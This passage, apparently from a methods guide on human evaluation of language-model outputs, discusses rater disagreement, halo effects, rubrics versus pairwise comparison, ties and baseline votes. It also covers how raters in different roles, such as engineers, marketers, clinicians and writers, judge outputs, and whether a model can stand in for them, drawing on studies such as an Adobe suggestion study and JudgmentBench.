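An average can hide this kind of disagreement. Miletić and Falk compared 200 passages written by researchers with versions that GPT-3.5 had edited. Two raters judged each pair. On average they preferred the edited versions for clarity and excitement, with modest effect sizes of 0.38 and 0.26. The average effects for authenticity (0.12) and trustworthiness (0.10) were close to zero, even though some raters clearly favoured the human text on those two criteria and others strongly preferred the edited one. In interviews afterwards, five participants said they had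 found every criterion except clarity hard to judge.

They had also tried to guess which passages a model had edited, and mostly expressed negative views of AI-edited writing, even though the ratings overall favoured it. Answers to questions about trust or authenticity can therefore reflect a rater's opinion of AI as well as of the text. The word "useful" is less affected by this problem, but an engineer who distrusts chat assistants may still answer "How likely are you to select" with the assistant in mind.

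### One impression spread over several criteria

Ratings on five criteria are not always independent evidence, because a rater who likes one output may mark it as better on everything. Researchers call this the halo effect. P1's answers in the Adobe study may be an example. In the counts recovered from Shen and colleagues' percentages, the new system won 59 of P1's 102 comparisons on relatedness, 58 on usefulness and 57 on discoverability.

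P1 may have applied one overall preference to every criterion, a halo effect. Among the comparisons where P1 named a winner, the new system won 73% on relatedness, 74% on validity, 72% on usefulness and 72% on discoverability. P1 called most comparisons a tie on validity and diversity, which seems to count against a halo, but P1 may have needed a larger difference before naming a winner on validity. The new system won only 57% on diversity, though with 21 judgments there are too few to tell whether that criterion really differs.

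These totals cannot settle the matter, because they do not show whether the new system won the same comparisons each time. If P1's answers on relatedness and usefulness had been unrelated, it would have won on both in about 34 comparisons:

102 × (59/102) × (58/102) ≈ 33.5

If a single impression had decided both, that number would be close to 58. Adobe could find the real figure in its data. But even 58 would not prove a halo effect, because some criteria legitimately overlap. Few people would choose an off-topic question as their next one, so a set that loses on relatedness should often lose on usefulness too.

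E1, an engineer, clearly separated usefulness from discoverability, the two criteria in the paper's headline result. E1 was almost evenly split on usefulness (26 to 24) but favored the new system on discoverability (37 to 15). So in at least 11 of 60 comparisons, E1 thought the new suggestions were better for discovery but not more likely to be picked. The two answers are compatible, as the profile richness example showed.

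Raters in other studies have also distinguished between criteria. Gienapp and colleagues measured how closely the winners on one criterion matched those on another, using Kendall's tau, a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Covering more aspects correlated fairly closely with explaining in more detail (0.57) but only weakly with being easier to follow (0.18). However, they calculated these correlations from the combined verdicts of several workers, and combining verdicts can hide halos in individual workers' answers.

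Martynov and colleagues tried to remove overlap between criteria before rating began. Five of the researchers reviewed all 231 pairs of 22 candidate criteria and merged most of the pairs that at least three of them considered related, which left 13 criteria. In the resulting ratings, no two criteria had a correlation above 0.13. Different panels rated different groups of criteria, which probably helped keep the correlations low, since one rater's overall impression could not affect the scores someone else gave.

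### Rubrics against direct comparison

A team that distrusts overall impressions might use a rubric, which breaks quality into many small requirements, each worth points, and have raters check each output against it. Anyone can then see why an output scored badly. Martynov and colleagues prefer detailed scoring for this reason and describe side-by-side comparison as costly and less consistent.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested comparisons and rubric scoring on the same 30 legal tasks with practising attorneys. Because neither method can fairly serve as the standard for judging the other, the researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to produce work at three levels of quality for each task, then checked which method put the three in the intended order. An attorney with more than 30 years' experience had confirmed that the differences resembled those in the work of junior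 lawyers. The practising attorneys made 1,530 comparisons and gave 1,539 rubric scores, using rubrics that other legal experts had written for each task.

Comparisons recovered the intended order far better than rubrics did, with an average rank correlation of 0.908 against 0.150, where 1 is a perfect match. The gap was smaller for single judgments. An attorney comparing two outputs favoured the better one 66.9% of the time, while rubric scores favoured it 54.2% of the time, and guessing would achieve 50%. Many modestly accurate comparisons together produce a nearly correct ranking. Comparisons also took less than half as long as rubric scoring.

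The result depends on how the researchers created the differences in quality. If their prompts changed things that earned no points under the rubrics, such as judgment or tone, the rubric scores were unlikely to reflect those changes. But real rubrics have the same weakness, because the people who write them have to anticipate everything that matters. Gienapp and colleagues found that comparison had a similar advantage in a study that used untrained workers and much simpler questions. When workers scored answers one at a time on a four-point scale, agreement was only 0.21, even after the correction for unreliable workers.

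The overall impression that causes halos probably helps with direct comparison. An experienced person's general impression is good evidence of which system is better overall, but it interferes when a team wants to know whether the new system is better at discovery in particular. A practical compromise is to have raters compare outputs on a few named criteria and then say which one they prefer overall. If raters keep preferring a system that loses on every named criterion, the criteria leave out something the raters care about.

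### Does rated usefulness predict use?

Rosset and colleagues could check their judges' labels against users' clicks. Judges labelled 32.0% of the suggestions from Bing's existing system as useful and 43.4% of those from a new one, a relative rise of 36%. Relevance rose by only 0.5%. In a week-long A/B test on Bing, the new suggestions increased clicks by 8.9% when they appeared near the top of the results page and by 6.4% when they appeared at the bottom.

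The usefulness ratings correctly predicted which system people would click on more, while the relevance ratings showed almost no difference between the two. This comparison covered only one pair of systems in one search engine. It shows that ratings and clicks moved in the same direction, but not how many extra clicks a given rise in ratings will bring. Clicks rose much less than rated usefulness, and the share of searches that Bing counts as successful grew by only 0.05%.

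Clicks are an imperfect measure of usefulness. Rosset and colleagues also trained a model only to predict which suggestions people had clicked in the past. It scored 73.5 out of 100 on this task, against 71.3 for the new system, so a team judging by past clicks alone would have chosen it. Yet judges found only 24.5% of its suggestions useful. Nearly a third of them repeated the user's query, perhaps because people click on a better-worded version of what they just typed. The researchers did not try this model on live users, so nobody knows whether it would have won more clicks.

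Adobe could check how well its raters predicted customers' clicks by showing customers the same pairs of suggestion sets at random. It could then measure how often each rater's preferred set drew more clicks, separately for customers in engineering and in marketing. P1 and P2 would be good stand-ins for marketers if their choices matched marketers' clicks better than the engineers' choices did.

Customers can discover a feature without clicking on a suggestion, so discovery has to be measured differently. Adobe could record whether customers start using a feature in the weeks after a suggestion mentions it, and compare them with similar customers who did not see the suggestion. This takes longer than counting clicks, but it is much closer to what Norman meant.

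### Writing and piloting a criterion

People often find out what they mean by a criterion only after trying to apply it, which researchers call criteria drift. In *EvalAssist*, Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025) watched 15 engineers and data scientists write criteria for AI judges. The participants reworded their criteria to be more specific or more general, and sometimes changed their earlier judgments instead. They preferred to compare outputs directly when criteria were subtle or subjective, and to score them separately when they wanted clarity and control over each item.

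Similarly, the experts who worked with Martynov and colleagues found single answers creative until they read outputs from 20 models in a row. When asked for a tense conversation between lovers, almost every model had included rain outside the window and whitened knuckles. The researchers then showed such examples to all the raters before the main round so that they would not reward clichés as original.

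A team can allow for this drift by settling the wording in a pilot:

1. Write down which decision depends on the criterion and whose preferences or knowledge matter for it. If the team cannot name a result that would change the decision, it can drop the criterion.
2. Choose between "you" and a described person, and use exactly the same wording in the instructions, on the form and in the published results.
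3. Ask about one thing at a time. Adobe's validity question covered both whether a suggestion was a proper question and whether the assistant could answer it, and a set can win on one and lose on the other.
4. Read varied outputs from both systems before fixing the definition. Ashktorab and colleagues recommend exposure to diverse tasks because people otherwise tailor a criterion too closely to the first few examples.
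5. Add examples of a clear win for each side and of at least two hard cases, with the reasoning for each. Name common failures, as Bing's guidelines did.
6. Have at least two people from each role judge the same few dozen pairs and write a reason for each answer. If their reasons describe different qualities, rewrite the question. If they describe the same quality but different needs, the wording works and the disagreement is real.
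7. Include some pairs built to pull the criteria apart, such as a set of neat questions about familiar features against a set that introduces a new one. A rater who picks the same winner on every criterion for these pairs is probably following one overall impression. Put the criteria on separate screens or give them to different raters.
8. Fix the wording, set the pilot answers aside and start again with new pairs. If the wording changes later, the earlier answers belong to a different question.

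Here is how Adobe's two main criteria might read after this treatment. The first is for raters who do the job in question themselves:

> **Usefulness.** Imagine you asked this question at work and have just read this answer. Which set's best question, if answered, would help you more with what you would do next? Do not count questions that repeat what you asked or what the answer already explained.

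The form no longer asks raters to predict clicks, which Adobe can count itself. It asks instead how valuable the answer is, which clicks do not show. The form should first ask whether the question could come up in the rater's own job. If an engineer says no, their comparison cannot represent what engineers want, and the team should give the pair to someone else.

> **Discoverability.** The person who asked this question has used only the features listed here. Which set is more likely to make this person aware of another feature that would help with their work? Count features, not general information. Ignore whether the person would click.

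The list of features would come from the customer's usage records, with a short description of the person's work beside it. Raters would not have to guess what a novice has used. They would only have to judge whether a suggestion points to something outside the list and whether it would be useful, and their knowledge of the product would help them do that.

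## Choosing which roles to ask, and how far roles are known to differ

The usefulness question above needs raters who do the job it asks about, and the discoverability question needs raters who know the product well. Few teams can get every rater they want, because customers are hard to recruit and specialists cost more than crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) paid dietitians and psychologists $75 each to compare 25 pairs of answers in detail. They paid crowd workers $12 an hour to say which answer in each pair was better overall.

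### What each kind of rater can judge

| Rater | Well placed to judge | Badly placed to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Actual users | Whether an output fits their situation, and what they would do next | Errors outside their knowledge; what other users need |
| Colleagues standing in for users | Whether an output matches how the product works | What a customer would find new or confusing |
| Domain experts | Accuracy, omissions and risks | Whether a layperson would understand or act on it |
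| Crowd workers | Readability and general appeal | Specialist accuracy; the needs of a job they do not do |
| A model told to play a role | Clearly defined features of a text, in large numbers | What people in that role would choose, unless the team has checked |

A marketer at a client company can best say which of Adobe's suggested questions they would ask next, and an Adobe engineer whether the assistant could answer it. Crowd workers who had never seen the platform could still judge whether the questions in a set differ from one another.

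*COACH meets QUORUM* (Ng, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), a study of a diary app for Dutch cancer patients and survivors, shows how much each group of raters can miss. The study used GPT-4o to write lifestyle advice from users' entries on sleep, mood and activities. Nineteen users rated the advice they had received, six cancer information specialists rated 50 sampled pieces of advice, and two developers checked individual claims against the diaries.

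One user objected that the advice recommended turning to friends and family, even though social activities tired them out, which no expert could have known. The experts complained in 22 remarks that the Dutch was too difficult for many readers. Users did not seem to mind, perhaps because the volunteers were better educated than most patients. The developers found that about a fifth of the claims about users' data did not match the diaries, but the users' and experts' ratings did not suggest a problem on that scale. The experts could not have found these errors because, for privacy reasons, the researchers could not show them the diaries.

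Laypeople can also miss things that matter to them. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice, once with no assigned role, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. The "friend" more often endorsed the poster's account of what had gone wrong and who was to blame, which may keep a person upset. When two clinically trained raters both found such an endorsement, the majority of lay raters found it only 60% of the time. Lay raters also thought the friend and therapist replies were about equally helpful, so a team that asked only which reply people liked would have missed the difference.

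### Writers and general readers on the same excerpts

Two groups can also give opposite answers to the same question. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual graduate degree in creative writing, and 516 college-educated general readers to compare short literary excerpts. Each comparison was between an excerpt by a human writer and one by AI, both imitating a well-known author. Without knowing who had written which, raters picked a winner for faithfulness to the author's style and another for quality of writing.

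The AI excerpts came from two set-ups. In the first, the researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old, instructions and a few examples. In the second, they fine-tuned ChatGPT by training it further on an author's complete works. The table gives each group's odds ratio, where a value above 1 favours AI, and the share of comparisons that the AI excerpt won in brackets.

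| AI excerpt | Criterion | MFA writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Style | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) |
| Prompted | Quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Fine-tuned | Style | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| Fine-tuned | Quality | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the percentages for fine-tuned excerpts, and those for prompted excerpts follow from the odds ratios. The ratios look more dramatic than the choices behind them because each one divides the odds of picking the AI excerpt by the odds of picking the human one. For the 74% in the table:

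- odds of picking AI: 0.74 / 0.26 = 2.85
- odds of picking the human: 0.26 / 0.74 = 0.35
- odds ratio: 2.85 / 0.35 ≈ 8.1

The writers' ratio of 0.13 on quality, which the paper describes as an eight-fold preference for human writing, therefore means they chose the human excerpt just under three times as often as the AI one. That is still a strong preference, and it contradicts the general readers' verdict. A publisher choosing between prompted AI and human writers would have made opposite decisions depending on which group it asked.

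The writers also agreed with one another far more than the general readers did. On the prompted excerpts, the writers' kappa was 0.58 for style and 0.41 for quality, compared with 0.10 and 0.08 among general readers. The general readers' 57% preference for AI on quality is still a fairly precise average, because there were so many of them. It is useful for predicting how a large readership would divide, but hardly helps to predict which excerpt in a given pair the next reader will choose.

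After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI excerpts on both criteria. The gap between the groups narrowed from about 30 percentage points to 12 on quality, and from about 22 to 6 on style, with general readers still favouring AI by the wider margin. Because the two groups now preferred the same excerpts, a team that finds a role difference with one pair of systems cannot assume that it will persist with the next version. Writers also agreed more with one another on quality, with kappa rising to 0.67. General readers still agreed little with one another, though somewhat more on style (0.26) than on quality (0.12).

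Part of the explanation seems to be that writers disliked recognisable AI habits. Writers chose a prompted excerpt less often when a detection program gave it a higher probability of being AI-generated, and general readers' choices depended much less on this probability. Clichés and similar features accounted for about 16% of the effect among writers. Fine-tuning reduced the program's detection rate for AI excerpts from 97% to 3%.

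But the two groups differed in more than training, because the MFA raters had also written the human excerpts. Although none of them judged their own work, they may have favoured the kind of prose that writing programmes teach. The study is good evidence that a trained group and an untrained one can disagree on the same question, but it cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from working as a writer.

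### Engineers and other professionals at Scale AI

Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluation services to AI developers, has compared people by profession on a much larger scale. Its contributors get free use of a chat application with many models. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), the application sometimes offers to show two models' answers side by side. Users can prefer either one, choose "both good" or "both bad", or skip the comparison.

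In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (January 2026), Gu, Jeong and colleagues analysed 108,176 of these comparisons. They took each user's latest job title from a résumé and had a language model sort the titles into 12 professions. They then tested whether a user's profession helped predict which model would win, after allowing for style features such as length and formatting.

Including profession improved the statistical model. The test measures the size of that improvement, and the result was 392.6. If profession made no difference, the result would average about 209, the number of terms that profession added. When Gu and colleagues also allowed for the topic of the prompt, the result fell to 304.7, which is still far more than chance would produce but cuts the excess over 209 roughly in half. With over 100,000 comparisons, even small differences can be statistically significant, so the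 test doesn't show how often a lawyer and an engineer would choose different winners.

Gu and colleagues also looked at 32,535 comparisons on coding tasks. Software engineers and other users favoured different families of models, and engineers rated the four Claude 4.5 models more highly than other users did. A company choosing a coding assistant for its engineers could reasonably take this as a reason to ask engineers.

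Scale's data are weaker evidence that engineers would judge the same code differently, because users bring their own prompts. Technology professionals wrote half of the questions about running large-scale infrastructure, but only 19% of those about building and managing AI models. A lawyer's coding question probably differs in kind from an engineer's, and a model may be better at one kind than the other. Controlling for a topic as broad as "coding" cannot remove that difference. To separate the effect of role from that of task, Scale would have to show engineers and other users the same prompts and answers.

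Scale's other users are not typical of the public either. Their median age was 31 in 2025, and 89% had a college degree. Scale also has a commercial interest in showing that professional raters give different answers, though that does not make the finding wrong.

Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two unnamed models, also publishes occupational rankings, but it sorts the prompts by occupation, not the voters. Its ranking for software work therefore shows which models people prefer on software questions, whatever their own jobs.

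### Clinicians, patients and laypeople

Health researchers often collect ratings from several groups, but the groups seldom answer the same questions about the same outputs. In the Dutch diary study, tone and length were the only qualities that both users and experts rated. On a five-point scale, users rated the advice's tone 4.32 on average, and experts rated it 3.73. Their average ratings for length were closer, at 4.16 and 4.00. About a quarter of the experts' remarks raised concerns about tone and language, and some called the advice condescending or unsympathetic.

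That might be a role difference, since the specialists know how patients of many kinds react to advice. But users rated advice about their own lives, while experts rated a sample of advice to strangers. The experts also agreed very little with each other about tone (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.15). Their individual averages ranged from 3.00 to 4.12, a wider gap than the one between experts and users, so the difference might have disappeared with six other specialists.

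In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated the same answers to 30 medical questions from Reddit. The answers came from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Physicians rated qualities such as accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while laypeople rated how easy the answers were to act on, understand and trust. The paper concludes that physicians distinguished between the models but laypeople rated them all about equally well.

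Its own figures do not fully support this. Laypeople gave ChatGPT 4.36 out of 5 for actionability and Gemini 3.65, a wider gap than the physicians saw in accuracy (4.03 and 3.49). They rated Gemini easier to understand, at 4.20 against 3.83 for ChatGPT. Laypeople did distinguish between the models, but no model scored highest on every measure. The ChatGPT answers that physicians found more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand.

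A team could learn from this that more complete answers may be somewhat less clear, and could decide how much clarity it is willing to give up. It could not conclude that physicians and laypeople disagree, because the two questionnaires had no question in common. The laypeople were also volunteers with an average age of about 25, not the patients who had asked the questions.

In a study from October 2026, clinicians in different jobs answered the same questions. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts of replies to 51 messages from radiotherapy patients. One set of drafts came from Epic, which supplies the hospital's records software, and two came from systems the hospital manages itself. A physician, three residents or fellows, an advanced practice provider and a nurse rated the drafts without knowing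 their source.

Clinicians in all four roles thought the hospital's own drafts needed less editing than Epic's. For overall quality, the hospital's two systems averaged 4.27 and 4.39 out of 5, and Epic averaged 2.95. With a gap that large, roles were unlikely to disagree about whether the hospital's systems were better. The hospital's two systems scored much closer to each other, so a difference between roles could have changed which one ranked higher, but three of the four roles had only one rater.

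The nurse rated the messages as more difficult to answer than the other clinicians did, and often commented that someone should discuss a reply with the treating physician before sending it. This may reflect what nurses are allowed to decide alone, or equally the caution of one person with 12 years' experience. Agreement across the six clinicians was fairly good on empathy (average weighted kappa 0.61) and lowest on correctness (0.25). Shared professional knowledge evidently does not guarantee agreement about facts, although the clinicians' scores often differed by only one point.

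### People in one profession also disagree

Before a team concludes that engineers want something different from marketers, it needs to know how much engineers differ from one another. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied nine experts, three from language technology research and six from the IT industry, who had scored business proposals on criteria such as innovativeness and market size. The researchers tried to make a small language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, reproduce each expert's scores. Before any adaptation, the model exactly matched one expert's scores 34% of the time and another's 2% of the time.

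Distance from a model is an indirect way to compare people. An expert who tends to give the model's most common score will look close to it, and two experts can be equally far from it in opposite directions. Even so, such a wide range suggests that the experts used the scale very differently.

Lin and colleagues had each expert write down the criteria they applied, then added these to the information about the expert's background given to the model. The match improved for one expert, stayed the same for another and got worse for the other seven. The experts wrote their criteria after scoring the proposals, so they may have described a tidier process than they had followed. A team that interviews two engineers about what they value should therefore check the answers against what those engineers choose.

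The experts also rescored some of the proposals about three months later, and only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same. The rest moved by one point. The published shares (37.5%, 25% and 37.5%) are all multiples of an eighth, so they could come from as few as eight scores. This result is a reason to have raters score some items twice, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how often experts change their answers.

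Clinicians vary just as much in what they write. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians each replied to the same 40 patient messages. The researchers estimated that starting from a colleague's reply instead of a blank page would save a clinician about 24% of the editing, slightly less than the 26% saved by starting from the best commercial model's draft.

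The clinicians agreed more on the general kinds of content to include, with a score of 0.62, where 1 is a perfect match. But the score was only 0.06 for contingency plans, which tell a patient what to do if things get worse. Some clinicians said the burden these plans place on patients outweighs the benefit. This disagreement is about good practice, so better instructions to raters would not remove it.

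These figures probably overstate how much the clinicians would disagree in a pairwise comparison, because people who would write quite different replies can still prefer the same one of two drafts. The MFA writers, for example, reached moderate agreement when they only had to choose. But individual differences are large enough to matter in a study like Adobe's, where one product rater marked two-thirds of the usefulness comparisons as ties and the other marked only a fifth. With one or two people per role, researchers can't tell differences between individuals from differences between roles.

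### Why roles might differ

Raters may choose different winners because they notice different things or because they care differently about the same things. Cao, Liu and colleagues (*JudgeProfile*, 2026) separated these possibilities by asking raters which of two responses was better overall and which had more of a particular quality, such as detail. On 21 pairs of responses, seven raters agreed 92.8% of the time about the individual qualities but only 57.6% about the winner.

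The researchers chose those pairs because language models disagreed about them, and they did not group the people by role, so the result only suggests what may happen between engineers and marketers. Both groups might agree that one set of suggestions is more technical, but only the engineers might want it. A team can check whether this happens by adding a few questions to its form about individual qualities, such as how technical the suggestions are.

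The pattern may not hold for accuracy. When two language-model judges chose different winners, they agreed on individual qualities 85.9% of the time on average, but on factual accuracy only 64.2%. Raters may disagree about accuracy because some of them miss errors, and they can't weigh an error they haven't noticed.

Differences in knowledge can explain why roles disagree, and the evidence for this is fairly good. MFA writers reacted to AI habits that general readers tolerated, and lay raters missed many of the endorsements that clinicians found. A dietitian in the study by Szymanski and colleagues rejected an answer for making a misleading claim about carbohydrates. A team can test this explanation by pointing out the error to the other raters and asking them again. If they change their judgments, the disagreement came from a difference in knowledge rather than in what the groups wanted.

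Different tasks are another likely cause, since Scale's profession effect shrank greatly once the analysis controlled for topic. People also judge an answer by the work they would use it for, like the engineer and the marketer comparing sandbox suggestions above. If the difference disappears when both groups judge the same questions for the same purpose, the team should adapt the system to the task and doesn't need to ask users for their job titles.

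The consequences of a mistake may matter too, but the evidence is mainly comments. The psychologists objected to answers that suggested a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms, and one explained that patients then arrive with a fixed and possibly wrong idea of themselves. The nurse's wish to consult a physician also suggests that consequences matter. None of these studies varied the consequences while keeping everything else the same. A team could do so by telling half the raters in each role that a customer will act on the answer without checking it.

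The effect of familiarity with a product can be mistaken for a role difference if, say, the engineers in a study helped build the product and the marketers did not. The physicians with OpenEvidence accounts favoured that system more strongly than the other physicians did, perhaps because people who already like that kind of answer are more likely to sign up. Recording how long each rater has used the product takes very little effort and lets the team compare new and experienced users who do the same job.

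On current evidence, task and knowledge are the first explanations to check when groups of raters differ, because both can produce large differences and a team can test for both with the raters it already has.

### Can a model stand in for a role?

A team without any marketers might ask a language model to answer as a marketer. Szymanski and colleagues tested this kind of role-playing with GPT-4. They asked it to compare answers about diet and mental health, first without a role and then as an expert dietitian or clinical psychologist. The table shows how often GPT-4 agreed with human experts and with crowd workers on which answer was better overall.

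| Human raters | GPT-4 without a role | GPT-4 as an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Dietitians | 64% | 68% |
| Crowd workers, diet | 80% | 76% |
| Psychologists | 60% | 64% |
| Crowd workers, mental health | 80% | 76% |

Giving GPT-4 an expert role moved its judgments closer to the experts' and further from the crowd workers', as intended, but only by four percentage points, or one of the 25 questions in each field. Even in that role, GPT-4 agreed more with the crowd workers than with the experts. The experts agreed with one another 75% of the time in dietetics and 72% in mental health.

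Giving GPT-4 the role of a psychologist lowered its agreement with the psychologists on some criteria. Agreement about which answer was clearer fell from 70% to 40%, though this probably rests on only about ten questions. GPT-4 tended to treat more detail as greater clarity, while the psychologists preferred short, simple answers that would not overwhelm a worried reader. A model can apparently adopt a profession's vocabulary without being able to judge what its clients can use.

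GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones do well at recognising things that experts have defined. Chi and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5 written descriptions of nine behaviours to look for in emotional support, including agreement with the user's account of events. Both models substantially agreed with the clinically trained raters, on a task where crowd workers missed many cases. For criteria like these, a current model given a good definition may be a better substitute for an expert than an untrained person is.

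Predicting what people in a role would prefer is a different task, and agreement between models is poor evidence that they can do it, since they can make the same mistakes. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), model judges agreed on the better of two responses 78% of the time, with a kappa of 0.39, and somewhat less often when the intended user was a researcher. In the study by Lin and colleagues, the experts' stated criteria often worsened the match, so a more detailed description of the role may not make a model more accurate.

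A team may get better results by showing a model what people in the role have chosen. Cao, Liu and colleagues kept each model's judgments about 87 individual qualities fixed and learned how much each quality should count from past verdicts by people or benchmarks. Across 21 models, average agreement with the people's or benchmarks' verdicts on new pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. In a test of four models, 256 labelled pairs per dataset were enough for gains of 1.7 to 4.1 points.

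That study's method could be used to learn separate weights for engineers and marketers, though nobody in the study did this. A team that had collected 256 comparisons from engineers would already have their judgments of the current system, so the learned weights would save effort only on later versions. The team could use the weights to screen those versions, and go back to the engineers from time to time in case their preferences change with the outputs, as the MFA writers' did.

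Before a team relies on a model to stand in for an engineer, it should compare the model's answers with those of real engineers and real marketers on pairs not used for training. The model should match the engineers more often than it matches the marketers, and more often than it does when given no role. GPT-4 in the role of a dietitian failed the first test and passed the second by about one question.

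## Reading "equally good" and "baseline better"

P1 and P2 both held product roles, but P2 answered "equally good" on usefulness far more often. P2 may have noticed fewer differences than P1, or may have needed a larger difference before choosing one output, and the answers don't show which. A vote for the baseline is just as ambiguous, because a rater who sees no difference can still choose the baseline.

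### What "equally good" can mean

| Reason for the tie | Example from Adobe's task | How a team could check |
|---|---|---|
| Both outputs are good enough | Each set has a question the rater would gladly ask next | Ask whether each set passes on its own |
| The rater sees no difference | Both sets ask the same things in other words | Ask whether the rater can tell them apart |
| Strengths cancel out | One set has the better next step, the other the better new topic | Ask for a reason |
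| Too little information | The rater does not know whether the assistant could answer | Offer "cannot tell" as an answer |
| Little effort | The rater is tired, and a tie is the quickest way to finish | Time the answers, and include a few pairs with an obvious winner |

These reasons for a tie lead to different decisions. If both sets are good enough, the team can keep whichever system is cheaper. If each set is better in its own way, a set that combined them would probably beat both. A tie from a rater who was hurrying or lacked information is not evidence about the systems.

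Shen and colleagues take the many ties on validity (68.5%) as a sign that the model reliably writes valid questions. That is probably part of the explanation. But validity also covered whether the assistant could answer the questions, and the form had no option for raters who could not tell, so some of them presumably chose "equally good".

P2's ties look more like a general habit. P2 answered "equally good" between 67% and 75% of the time on every criterion, while E1's share ranged from 13% on usefulness to 80% on validity. P2 may have needed a clear difference before naming a winner, or may have grown tired, since P2 judged more pairs than any of the other three published raters.

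### What "baseline better" can mean

A rater may choose the baseline because its output is better on the criterion, for example when the new suggestions repeat something the assistant has just explained. The rater may also have different priorities from other raters. An engineer may want the next technical step, while a marketer wants a new idea. In that case the vote is evidence about the rater's needs as much as about the system.

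Other votes for the baseline do not reflect its quality. A rater who sees no difference may guess. Some raters also favor one side, for example by choosing the right-hand set whenever they are unsure, so the baseline wins those comparisons when it is on the right.

A model's work can lose to the baseline and still be usable. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) tested language models on office tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals blindly compared each model's work with a human expert's, which served as the baseline. Other professionals then reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost. In about 29% of their ratings, they judged GPT-5's work bad or catastrophic. In another 23%, they disagreed with the original verdict and preferred GPT-5's work. In the remaining half or so, they judged it "acceptable but subpar", meaning usable but weaker than the human's. The reviewers could not rate the two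 as equal, which may have pushed some close cases into the other categories.

E2's answers in the Adobe study are consistent with guessing. Across the five criteria, E2 chose the new system 51 times and the baseline 48 times, and the split was nearly even on most criteria. But E2 could also have had firm preferences that happened to favour each system about equally often.

Showing some pairs again later, with the sides swapped, would distinguish these possibilities. A rater with a firm preference picks the same output both times. A rater who guesses picks the same output half the time, and one who always picks the right-hand side never does. If a rater who doesn't favor either side picks the same output in 80% of repeats, about 60% of the original choices reflect firm preferences and the other 40% are guesses, half of which match by chance.

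### Guesses inflate both shares but not the gap

Suppose raters guess in some share of comparisons, g, and that their guesses split evenly between the two systems. Each system's published share then contains its real wins plus half of the guesses:

- new better = real wins for the new system + g/2
- baseline better = real wins for the baseline + g/2

Subtracting one line from the other removes g/2, so guessing doesn't change the net preference. The separate shares are much less certain. On usefulness in the Adobe study, the baseline won 27.8% of judgments and the new system 35.4%, a gap of 7.6 points. If nobody guessed, both shares reflect real preferences. If every vote for the baseline was a guess, an equal number of votes for the new system were guesses too, and the new system really won only 7.6% of judgments.

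If all the baseline's wins were guesses, the new suggestions helped in a few cases and did no harm in the rest. But if all those wins were real, the new suggestions made things worse in more than a quarter of cases, and it may be worth finding out which ones.

The truth is probably somewhere between them. E1 called 48 of 60 comparisons a tie on validity but only eight on usefulness. Because E1 was so willing to answer "equally good", they had little reason to guess on usefulness, though they may still have done so.

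Guesses also cancel out only on average. The ten raters probably made 291 decisive judgments on usefulness. If each had been an independent coin flip, a gap of about 17 in either direction would have been typical, compared with the actual gap of 35.

Guesses also don't always split evenly between the two systems. Adobe shuffled the order, so a habit of choosing the question on one side would have helped both systems equally. But a habit of choosing the shorter question could have favored the new system, because its prompt limited questions to 15 words and the baseline's may have had no such limit. Before relying on the net preference, a team should check whether its raters' choices follow length or some other surface feature.

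### Easy questions produce more ties

Draws may depend more on the question than on the models. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines three sets of votes from the Arena website. The largest had 106,000 votes on 55 models, and the others covered models that search the web and models that interpret images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each set were draws.

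Rating systems borrowed from chess treat a draw as evidence that two players are equally strong, so they move the two ratings closer together. Tang and colleagues went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the ratings so far and then updating the ratings. They did this once with updates after draws and once without. Skipping the updates after draws improved predictions slightly with all four rating systems tested, by 0.5% to 3.0% on average, even though draws were still among the results to predict. With Elo, the best-known of these systems, accuracy on the web-search votes rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gain did not come from using less data.

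To find out what predicts a draw, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score 3,000 of the questions for difficulty and subjectivity, from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. If 35% of all votes are draws, about 48% of votes on the easiest questions would be draws. Intermediate scores made no clear difference, and the gap between the two models' ratings made little.

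The explanation is plausible, since any decent model can answer a very easy question and two correct answers to a factual question look much alike. But GPT-4.1 supplied the scores, and the questions that are easy for a model may differ from those that are easy for people. Tang and colleagues do not report checking its scores against human ones.

This is not a reason for a team comparing only two systems to discard its ties. Tang and colleagues wanted to rank dozens of models, and a tie on an easy question adds little to a ranking. Adobe wanted to know whether a new prompt would make a difference to its users, and the 35% of usefulness judgments that were ties are part of the answer. It is more practical to look at which inputs produce the ties. If most come from simple requests, such as finding a sandbox's ID, the team could test harder questions, as long as it reports how common these are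 in real use.

### Ties vary with the criterion and the rater's age

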